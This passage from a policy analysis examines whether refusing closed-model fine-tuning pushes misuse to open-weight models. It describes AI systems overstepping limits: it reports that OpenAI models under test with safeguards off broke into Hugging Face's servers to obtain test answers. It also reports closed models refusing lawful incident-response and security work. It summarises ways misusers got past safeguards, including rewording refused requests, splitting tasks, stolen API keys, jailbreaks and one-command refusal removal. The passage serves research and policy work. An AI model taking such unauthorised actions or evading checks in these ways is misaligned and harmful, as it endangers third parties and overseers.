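A test like that would show what a refused user could do with an open-weight model, but not how many would do it. The most direct evidence comes from the reports OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish on the misusers they catch. Where these reports show what someone did after a refusal or a ban, the person usually tried a closed model again. A few operators also ran their own models.

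Nearly all of this evidence is about prompting. None of the cases below began with a company refusing to fine-tune a model, so they are only indirect evidence of what a customer would do after such a refusal.

### Trying a closed model again

The easiest response to a refusal is to ask the same model in a different way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives several examples from operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. The user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target. A company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia and had about a thousand fake social media accounts negotiated milder wording when Claude objected. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious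 requests from an Iranian hacker, but its safeguards worked less well when the hacker split the project into small, harmless-looking tasks.

Someone who loses an account can open another. One person in Bangladesh, who produced fake political news for rural viewers, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda operation, "Stop News", that returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. The operation then used ChatGPT mainly for text and made its videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI couldn't identify those tools, so some of the work may have moved to open-weight models.

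Others steal API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service and charge the cost to an account. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist spent a month in the spring of 2026 attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, using AI only through stolen keys. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks. Stolen keys also get around identity checks, because they belong to customers the provider has already approved.

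These thieves may have thought Claude much better than any open-weight model, but Anthropic points out that they also benefit because the victim pays for the computing and the attacks appear to come from the victim's account. Someone running an open-weight model has to pay for the hardware and can't use a victim's account to hide their identity.

A user can also go to another closed provider. OpenAI linked an operation it had disrupted in 2024 to one that Anthropic later found on Claude. In a case in Kenya, OpenAI told Anthropic about banned users returning to OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to someone using Claude to write political posts that looked like spontaneous public opinion. Some closed models are easier to misuse than others. According to The Next Web, the safety nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts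 that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request.

People who misuse models also seem willing to settle for weaker closed ones. Every operation in Anthropic's report, except one case of illicit distillation, used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos. Anthropic attributes this to the stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos, at least for hacking. But those two models were available for only part of the period the report covers, so the pattern doesn't prove that the safeguards work.

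Even criminals who advertise a model of their own may be reselling a closed one. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers presented in underground markets as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards they had bypassed. Another group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Its customers paid for what they thought was a closed model when open ones were free, though some may just have wanted a discount.

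If one company tightens its rules, some of the misuse it stops will probably move to competitors' closed models, where the provider can still notice it and close the account.

### Operators with models of their own

Anthropic describes about 30 operations involving hacking, propaganda, surveillance or weapons. In at least three, the operators also had a model that ran on their own equipment, or were building one into their product.

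The clearest case is in Mali, where a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence agency used Claude to build a surveillance platform. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number, using a language model that runs on the agency's own machines. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the design work, but the agency still has the platform.

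A Chinese defence researcher connected a self-hosted model to software that Claude had helped write for planning attacks on air defences. A group of Russian freelancers designed attack drones that would carry a small language model on board. Anthropic doesn't name the models in these cases, but they were probably open-weight, because customers don't get a copy of a closed model.

Anthropic doesn't suggest that a ban drove any of these operators to use local models. In Mali, Claude did the engineering and the local model became part of the finished product. A ban can stop further engineering, but operators keep the code Claude has already written. A group in Yemen that used Claude to develop software for guided rockets had likewise built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

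OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comes closest to documenting a switch to open-weight models. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports from this user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

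The campaign may have used one of those models instead of ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't know. The user had already listed the plan's main elements in the refused request, and the campaign broadly followed them. An organisation with hundreds of staff could easily have filled in the rest without AI.

The refusal may not have mattered much. None of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. The user said social media companies took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which probably hurt it more than losing ChatGPT's help.

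Some operators with easy access to open-weight models still prefer closed ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that wrote propaganda about American technology and trade policy. Both used ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China, and had to disguise their location to reach it. They could have used a Chinese model without disguising their location. OpenAI says it can't determine why they didn't. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote more natural English, or they were used to it.

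### What a company cannot see after a ban

At least four of the nearly 50 case studies in these reports involve a locally run model. This doesn't show what share of misusers use open weights, because a company finds misuse by monitoring its own service, so practically everyone it catches is using a closed model.

The same bias affects what the reports show about switching. Suppose a company bans 100 misusers. Forty open new accounts, 40 start using an open-weight model and 20 give up. If the company catches half of those who return, its next report will describe 20 people who came back to a closed model and nobody who switched to an open one. The company can't tell the 40 who switched from the 20 who gave up.

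Outsiders occasionally see what banned users do next. OpenAI banned a small group of accounts used to write propaganda about the South China Sea. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found part of the same network, which had kept operating on X after the ban. The operators may have moved to another model, opened new ChatGPT accounts or written the posts themselves.

OpenAI also caught a Chinese-speaking phishing group asking ChatGPT what they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead, or with which model. This might be the start of a switch to another company's model, after which OpenAI can no longer see what the user does.

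Investigators who start from the victim avoid some of this bias. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins as well as on misuse of Google's own model, Gemini. But a victim can't always tell which model an attacker used. Days after detecting its July break-in, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it didn't know whether the attacker had used a hosted or an open-weight model, and the attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own models.

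News of "open-source" attacks can also mislead readers about whether the model was open. According to Axios, researchers at Dream found that open-source AI agents took part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent combines a model with software that lets it use tools and carry out a series of steps. That software can be open-source while the model is closed. Two of the groups Anthropic caught used publicly available agent software of this kind, and both had been using Claude, a closed model.

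### Altered open-weight models

Another way to look for displaced misuse is to count open-weight models whose refusals someone has removed and see what people build with them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. It also found 1,643 programs that used or recommended such models.

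Before November 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of its inner workings. A new tool then reduced the job to a single command, and the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to 338.

The number of programs built on altered models had started to climb earlier. GitHub gained about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, with growth accelerating from around mid-2025. This timing fits the spread of Ollama, popular software for easily downloading and running models, better than it fits the arrival of the new tool. How easily people can install an altered model therefore seems to matter more than how many exist. This supports the argument that effort deters people, but it also means the deterrent is getting weaker.

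10a Labs classified 411 of the programs, a quarter of the total, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of all the programs, and security tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%. Many people who want a model that doesn't refuse may want it for fiction, sexual role-play or lawful security work.

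These numbers are rough because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The study also doesn't measure how many people use the programs. GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it or show approval, and the programs had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. Most of the programs probably have few users, though a fraudster can still do harm with a tool that nobody else uses.

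Many of the altered models are also fairly weak. About 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop and a tiny fraction of GLM-5.3's size. 10a Labs also cites an earlier study in which altered models complied with only 74% of unsafe requests.

People who don't want to install anything can pay for access. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned an altered version of an open model made by the French company Mistral. It charges 20 cents per million tokens read for one of its uncensored models. Another 110 of the programs on GitHub connect to the messaging app Telegram, where someone with no technical skill can use an altered model by sending it messages. For people who want only a model that doesn't refuse, switching to an altered open model can therefore be about as easy as using a closed service.

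Axios reports in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that within about a week of the release of GLM-5.2, an open model, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around its refusals. They could have retrained it, but some found that simple prompts were enough. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security firm Halcyon, told Axios that attackers who had been buying criminal AI services and stolen keys could now build their own tools with GLM-5.2.

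It is less clear whether many have done so. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the forum discussions, also said that much of the AI-generated malware seen so far isn't very good, and that criminals aren't yet skilled enough with AI to do what they want with it. The forum posts show interest in a substitute, but not that the posters had lost access to a closed model or went on to attack anyone.

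### Images of sexual abuse

People who misuse AI most clearly rely on open models when generating images. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

This could result from displacement, if offenders moved to open models because closed services blocked them. But many may never have considered a closed service, since the provider could record their requests and report them to the police. Their choice would then be due to fear of being caught, not limits on fine-tuning.

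In either case, tighter limits on closed image services would now prevent little of this abuse, but removing the existing limits could increase it. People who lack the skill to use an open model would have an easier tool, and some of them might start making images they otherwise wouldn't.

### The refused security team

Hugging Face, a lawful user, made the best-documented switch from a closed model to an open one while investigating the July 2026 break-in.

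*OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been running a hacking test on an unreleased model with its safeguards turned off. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models involved guessed that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them. The article cites a Bloomberg report that this took hours and would have taken a skilled human weeks.

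Hugging Face wanted AI to reconstruct the timeline of an intrusion from its logs, find out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The closed models it tried first didn't help because, it wrote, their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The team used GLM-5.2 to finish in hours what it says would usually take days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack with open models by the time OpenAI's staff got in touch.

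Willison calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Hugging Face was more cautious, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised security teams to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

Hugging Face also had reason to favour an open model because running GLM-5.2 on its own servers kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. Some security teams would therefore choose an open model even if closed models never refused them.

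The refusal probably delayed Hugging Face at a bad moment. A hospital or small business would have been worse off, because it is unlikely to have the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.2, or staff who know how. Unskilled defenders therefore often can't get around a restriction that skilled criminals may be able to evade.

Closed models have refused other lawful users too. A developer said the open-weight Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had declined to work on, though SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this is one user's claim. When SaferAI tested models' hacking abilities, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the test, The Next Web reports.

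### Researchers and businesses

Researchers had less to lose from the closure of fine-tuning services, because many of them were already using open models. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined papers published between 2019 and 2024 and found 258 that used open models in ways that required access to the weights, including fine-tuning, compressing models and studying their internal workings. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers almost always just prompted them.

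Closed fine-tuning services let customers supply data but give them little control over the training method, which may be what a researcher wants to study. And when a company retires a closed model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. Miller and colleagues chose their two sets of papers differently, so the numbers don't show what share of all researchers prefer open models. But they suggest that most academic fine-tuning could continue unchanged if every closed service shut down.

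Research on the closed services themselves is an exception. The 2023 experiment that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples was possible only because OpenAI let outsiders fine-tune the model. If a company offers fine-tuning only to a few partners, independent researchers can't run such tests unless the company gives them access too.

Businesses that had built products on fine-tuned closed models are probably affected more. They have to rewrite their prompts for a newer model, move to another closed service or train an open model, and then test the product again. Harvey, the legal-technology company, chose open weights, but it may have wanted a model of its own whether or not closed companies offered fine-tuning.

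### Vetted access as a remedy

Developers can reduce the burden on lawful users by giving approved customers a model with fewer refusals. Google does this with its cybersecurity versions of Gemini 4, and Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Similarly, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments before it released the weights, according to Axios.

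If Hugging Face had already had this kind of access, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. But a company under attack can't wait days for approval, so vetted access helps only those who apply beforehand. Large firms with security departments are likely to do that, while small businesses may not know such programmes exist until they are attacked.

Vetted access also gives criminals something to steal. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. All of them failed, but each additional approved customer gives thieves another possible way in.

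### Who switches

Whether misusers turn to open-weight models seems to depend less on their skill than on what they need the model for. One of the most capable groups in Anthropic's report, a Russian espionage operation whose targets included Ukrainian government and military staff, used Claude at every stage of its attacks. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh, who worked alone, also stuck with Claude. The Malian agency and the Chinese police unit, by contrast, were more like Hugging Face in that they had their own servers and sensitive data they had reason to keep there.

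At least some highly skilled attackers stayed with a closed model for as long as it worked for them, which is evidence against the claim that the people most intent on harm are the first to switch. We can't tell from Anthropic's report how common such attackers are, because it wouldn't include equally skilled attackers who left or who never used a closed model.

The type of misuse matters as well:

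- **Fraud.** OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that was likely cheating hundreds of Indonesian men a month with a fake dating service. Its chatbot, which played a flirtatious receptionist, ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes the scammers giving the chatbot instructions and doesn't mention any fine-tuning. If prompting is enough for fraud on this scale, a group like this has little need for fine-tuning, or for an open model to replace it.
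- **Propaganda.** Operators reword requests, open new accounts and combine several companies' models. At least one large Chinese operation also uses open-weight models.
- **Hacking.** Attackers steal access to closed models and are showing interest in open ones. How many have moved is unclear.
- **Surveillance.** The agency in Mali needed a model that it could run on its own machines, so a closed one was useful for building the system but not for operating it.
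- **Sexual abuse images.** Offenders already rely heavily on open models.

None of these cases shows a misuser who was refused fine-tuning by a closed provider and then trained an open-weight model instead. This may well happen, but if someone did it on their own computer, the company that refused them would have no record of it. The reports also don't show how many people give up after being refused, and the argument that restrictions work by adding effort depends on that number.

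## Whether open-weight models can be restricted too

The United States regulated sodium permanganate after cocaine producers started using it in place of a restricted chemical. A similar policy for AI would restrict the open-weight models that people can use in place of closed ones.

Most opportunities to restrict an open-weight model come before its developer publishes the weights. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI can't take back and people download more than 3 million times a month.

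### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's refusals because the model still contains the underlying knowledge. If a developer instead removes documents about dangerous pathogens from the data before training begins, an attacker has to teach the model the subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested data filtering by training models with about 7 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. The filter searched for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to check the flagged documents more closely. This took less than 1% as much computing as the training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat material (each step adjusts the weights once, using a batch of examples). However, the filter also discarded many harmless documents.

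Filtering doesn't always work this well. According to Casper and colleagues, an OpenAI team found one version ineffective for gpt-oss. The details of the filter may matter a great deal, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes their results hard to compare.

Filtering training data seems to work best when a developer removes a whole scientific field. It works less well on narrow topics, or on general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is therefore promising against biological weapons. It is nearly useless against fraud, because a model trained without any friendly, persuasive messages would be no good to honest users either. Hacking is a harder case, since people need much the same knowledge to fix a software flaw as to exploit it.

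A model can also use information that was left out of its training data. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a textbook or paper containing the answer, the models could still answer questions about biological threats. A model with web search might find such documents itself. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model trained without this information may also search for it poorly, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

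### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain. In one approach, the training program simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful examples and measuring how much the copy learns. It then adjusts the original so that a new copy would learn less from the same attack, and repeats the process many times.

Researchers who design defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the models, even the best defences last only several hundred training steps, and ordinary methods for making a model forget a subject fail within dozens. One likely reason is that the designers train their models against a few kinds of attack, while outsiders can try others. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general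 knowledge and fluency.

Some researchers have instead trained models on false information about dangerous procedures. So far, these models don't reliably give the false information when someone asks in a different way, and the training can also cause errors on related subjects.

Counting the fine-tuning steps a defence withstands may also make it look stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That effort might deter someone acting on impulse, but only until another person does the work and uploads the modified model. An attacker's main difficulty may be finding good training data, though it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

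### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing a model, a developer can fine-tune it for harm to see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the work and calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained the model on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and let it browse the web during training. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the retrained model with other open and closed models.

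It did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have slightly increased what people could do in biology compared with other open-weight models, but it wasn't a substantial advance. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much more realistic test than asking whether the original model refuses. But comparing a new model only with existing open ones can miss small increases that add up. Suppose each new release is 3% more capable in biology than the last, which most testers would call marginal. After 20 releases, the best open model would be about 80% more capable (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81), although every release had passed the test. Comparing each model with a fixed level of risk, as in the comparison with o3, avoids this problem.

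The result also depends on how good the attack is. Other people may have better data or methods, and they can keep trying for years after release. Further training can add a lot of ability, as it did for GLM-5.3. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained all its new ability from later training. In Z.ai's own tests with a two-hour limit, it solved 105 of 869 exploit-writing tasks, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. A government hacking unit might be able to match Z.ai's resources, though few criminals could.

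As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported deliberately fine-tuning it for harm before release.

### Holding back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. It had trained the model to find security flaws, and the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. During those two weeks, customers could use GLM-5.3 only through Z.ai's own service, so it was in effect a closed model.

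Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI governance organisation, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

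The weights were on Hugging Face by 28 August. The site had counted 94,403 downloads by 2 September, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze. A few days later, the count had passed 400,000 and other people had published 37 compressed versions.

The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. In September, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100% of simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so they had an interest in this result. But even much better safeguards might not have lasted, because anyone with the weights can try to train them away. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

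A delay can also give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the model. Z.ai said on the day of the announcement that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. That total doesn't include what its security partners found in the following two weeks. Cornelißen (2026) concludes in *GLM-5.3*, an article on a German AI news site, that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

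GLM-5.3 was already six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so two more weeks added little to the time defenders had. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no date for ending this rule. A company that plans to publish its weights can't keep such a rule for long, especially if it expects a rival to publish a better model first.

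A longer trial could teach a developer more about likely misuse. Casper and colleagues mention that developers could let outsiders fine-tune a model through a closed service before publishing its weights. The developer typically wouldn't screen the training data, because the aim would be to see what people try. A fine-tuning service like the one OpenAI is shutting down could therefore help a company decide whether to release a model's weights.

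A developer could also publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and sending data to and from the servers slows the model down.

### Hosting sites, rented hardware and licences

Once the weights are public, governments and developers can still set rules for the companies that most people rely on to find and run them. For example, GLM-5.3's licence requires some companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. The rule applies to companies that let customers run or fine-tune the model and that, together with their affiliates, have had revenue above $10 billion in any twelve-month period. Z.ai decides what the review involves.

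The threshold covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft but leaves out small hosting companies, which may do less to check their customers. Someone planning a fraud would presumably ignore the licence anyway. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has no such clause, and noze found that by 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model.

Rules for hosts would matter most for the largest models. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, compared with 320 billion for the Flash version. Cornelißen lists file sizes for the full model from 217 gigabytes, with a clear loss of quality, to 1,508 gigabytes. An Apple desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a medium-quality version. Most people who want to use the full model will therefore rent hardware or pay a host, and either company could check their identity.

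A company that only rents out processors usually sees less than a fine-tuning service does. It knows who is paying and how long the machines run, but it may never see the training file. A job that removes a model's refusals may take only minutes, so the company couldn't identify it by its size, and a rule requiring companies to report very large training runs wouldn't cover it.

Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can add filters. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, The Next Web reports. An app maker might want such a filter, but someone running a model at home can leave it out.

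Sites such as Hugging Face can remove altered models, but they struggle to find all the ones that break their rules because there are too many to test and uploaders can rename them. Researchers have developed ways to infer from a model's weights which earlier models it was derived from, which could help a site recognise a banned model under a new name. Removing a model doesn't delete the copies people already have, but it might deter casual users by making altered models harder to find.

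### The law in December 2026

The main US federal safety review leaves out open-weight models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers would give the government and selected partners up to 30 days' access before release. The government decides which models to include based partly on their hacking ability, but keeps the threshold secret.

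The White House's framework for testing AI models covers only closed models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Two people familiar with a White House meeting on 4 August said officials had told companies they wouldn't test open-weight models for now. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

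The exemption is hard to justify as a safety policy. If the government finds a problem in a closed model, the company can fix it even after release, whereas the weeks before release are the last chance to stop people from getting an open-weight model.

Congress is considering broader rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, describes three major proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which was law on 4 December. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. These powers could meaningfully restrict open-weight models if the government used them before publication, but they would do little to stop misuse from moving to those models if Congress copied the White House's exemption.

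The European Union's AI Act covers open-weight models. Their developers can skip some of the paperwork, but not if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". Under the Act, someone who modifies a model may create a new one and take on a developer's duties.

In practice, this applies to very few people. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest counting a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples uses a tiny fraction of that. The amount of computing is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is, so the threshold exempts someone who removes a model's refusals as well as a law firm that wants a drafting assistant.

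Williams and colleagues considered regulating modifiers more widely, but worried that they are too numerous and varied, and that the rules would discourage useful work. They would first require the original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, and would add narrow rules for modifiers if that wasn't enough. The developer of a closed model can comply by limiting fine-tuning, but the developer of an open model has to rely mainly on steps taken before release, such as filtering the data, testing the model or deciding not to publish it.

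A law can also ban models made for a particular crime. Williams and colleagues cite a 2025 British bill that would create an offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. Like a designer precursor, such a model has no lawful use, so banning it barely burdens other people.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through a website, an app or an API. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so it wouldn't affect the models people can download today. Future open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

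Even a simplified licence could let the Chinese government delay a release. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. But Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that China's existing AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse.

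### What limits would cost

AISI warns about open-weight models' hacking abilities but also describes their benefits. People can run them without sending any data to the developer, adapt them to specific tasks and pay only for the computing. The developer also can't change or withdraw them, so a business that fine-tunes one won't lose it the way businesses will lose their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models in January.

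Open weights are also useful for safety research. One of AISI's teams needs access to weights for some of its work, and Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models increase competition and strengthen defences against hacking, and that early restrictions would leave the market to a few closed companies. All three have commercial reasons to say so, but the competition argument is plausible. Hugging Face's staff relied on GLM-5.2 after a break-in, and the company's Clem Delangue says systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and thinks companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

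These objections are stronger against some restrictions than others. A ban on publishing weights would eliminate all of these benefits. Removing material about biological weapons from the training data would preserve privacy and competition, though it would make the model less useful to some biologists. Testing a model before release takes time and money that a small company may struggle to spare.

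The need for defence is a stronger argument against limiting models' hacking ability than against limiting their ability in biology, where defences take much longer to build. Filtering has also worked best in biology, so the case for restricting open models is stronger there than for hacking or fraud.

### Whether releases would move abroad

If one country restricted open-weight models, users could switch to models from another country, much as American methamphetamine users turned to Mexican supplies. The United States is badly placed to act alone because several of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Limits on American developers would leave the Chinese models available and might lead more American businesses to build on them.

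However, very few companies can train a leading model, which takes far more money and expertise than making methamphetamine. Most of these companies are in the United States or China. If both governments restricted releases, developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, could probably fill only part of the gap for some time.

Even if all new open-weight releases stopped, existing copies would stay in use, but they would fall further behind closed models. GLM-5.3, for example, was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If it had been the last open-weight model and closed models kept improving, it would be about a year and a half behind them a year later. Limits on fine-tuning the newest closed models would then keep their abilities out of reach for much longer than they do now.

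The gap might grow more slowly than this, because people could train the old weights further, including on closed models' answers. A halt would also not reduce misuse for which existing open models are good enough, such as writing fraudulent messages.

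## How to measure the net reduction in risk

To measure how much harm a fine-tuning restriction prevents, an evaluator has to estimate what misusers would have done with the closed model and what they do without it. Counts of refused fine-tuning jobs and closed accounts don't measure either of these.

### Why counting refusals is not enough

Suppose a provider refused 500 fine-tuning jobs last year and 1,000 this year. Its filter may have got better at catching misusers, or twice as many people may have tried to misuse the service. Or the provider may have made the filter stricter, in which case hardly any of the extra 500 jobs might have come from misusers.

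The number of banned accounts is also hard to interpret. The person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news could be counted as 29 bans, and might open another account the next day.

Refusal counts can also be too low because they leave out people who are deterred before they submit a job. For example, someone planning a fraud may give up after seeing that the provider requires a government ID. A provider that deterred nearly everyone would have almost no refusals to report.

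Finally, a count of refusals gives each one the same weight, whether the customer was a teenager who wanted a ruder chatbot or a gang that would have stolen from a thousand pensioners.

### Building the formula

A better measure starts with the harm that misusers would do if nobody restricted fine-tuning. For each group of similar misusers:

expected harm = number of people × chance that each succeeds × harm if they succeed

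Adding up the harm across the groups gives the total harm before the restriction. The unit could be dollars lost or people cheated, as long as it is the same throughout.

After the restriction, some misusers stay with the closed provider. They get past the screening or go back to prompting its ordinary models. The restriction's first effect is the harm misusers did before it minus the harm this group still does, which is how far harm would fall if all the other misusers gave up.

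Some of the others switch to an open-weight model instead of giving up, usually with a lower chance of success. The harm they do there must also be subtracted from the reduction in risk.

The last subtraction is for the extra harm that results from lost monitoring. Nobody monitors a private copy of a model or warns other companies about its user, whereas OpenAI was able to tell Anthropic about banned users in Kenya. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that misusers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, because those weaknesses are harder to find while a closed provider is monitoring them. To avoid double counting, an evaluator can estimate the harm switchers would do if they were still monitored, then add the extra harm they do because they are not.

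The full formula is:

net reduction = harm before − harm from those who stay − harm from those who switch − harm missed because monitoring was lost

The offset is the share of the first effect that substitution cancels:

offset = (harm from those who switch + harm missed because monitoring was lost) / (harm before − harm from those who stay)

If the lost monitoring matters enough, the offset can exceed 1, which means that the restriction has increased harm.

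### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a provider refuses all 100 people who would misuse its closed fine-tuning service. Ninety are novices, who rarely succeed and do little damage when they do, and ten are experts.

| | Novices | Experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of success with the closed model | 10% | 60% | |
| Harm per success | 1 | 20 | |
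| **Expected harm before** | 9 | 120 | 129 |
| People who switch to an open-weight model | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Chance of success with the open-weight model | 5% | 50% | |
| **Expected harm after** | 0.45 | 100 | 100.45 |

Nobody stays with the closed provider in this example, and lost monitoring counts as zero for now, so the net reduction is 129 − 100.45 = 28.55.

The restriction stops 81% of the people but only 22% of the harm. The offset is 100.45 / 129, or about 0.78. (This falls within the range of 0.62 to 0.83 estimated for American methamphetamine laws, but only by coincidence.)

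None of the experts gave up, but they do less damage because their tool is slightly worse, and this accounts for 20 of the 28.55 units of harm prevented. The 81 novices who gave up account for most of the remaining 8.55. A provider that judged its success by the number of people who gave up would miss most of the benefit.

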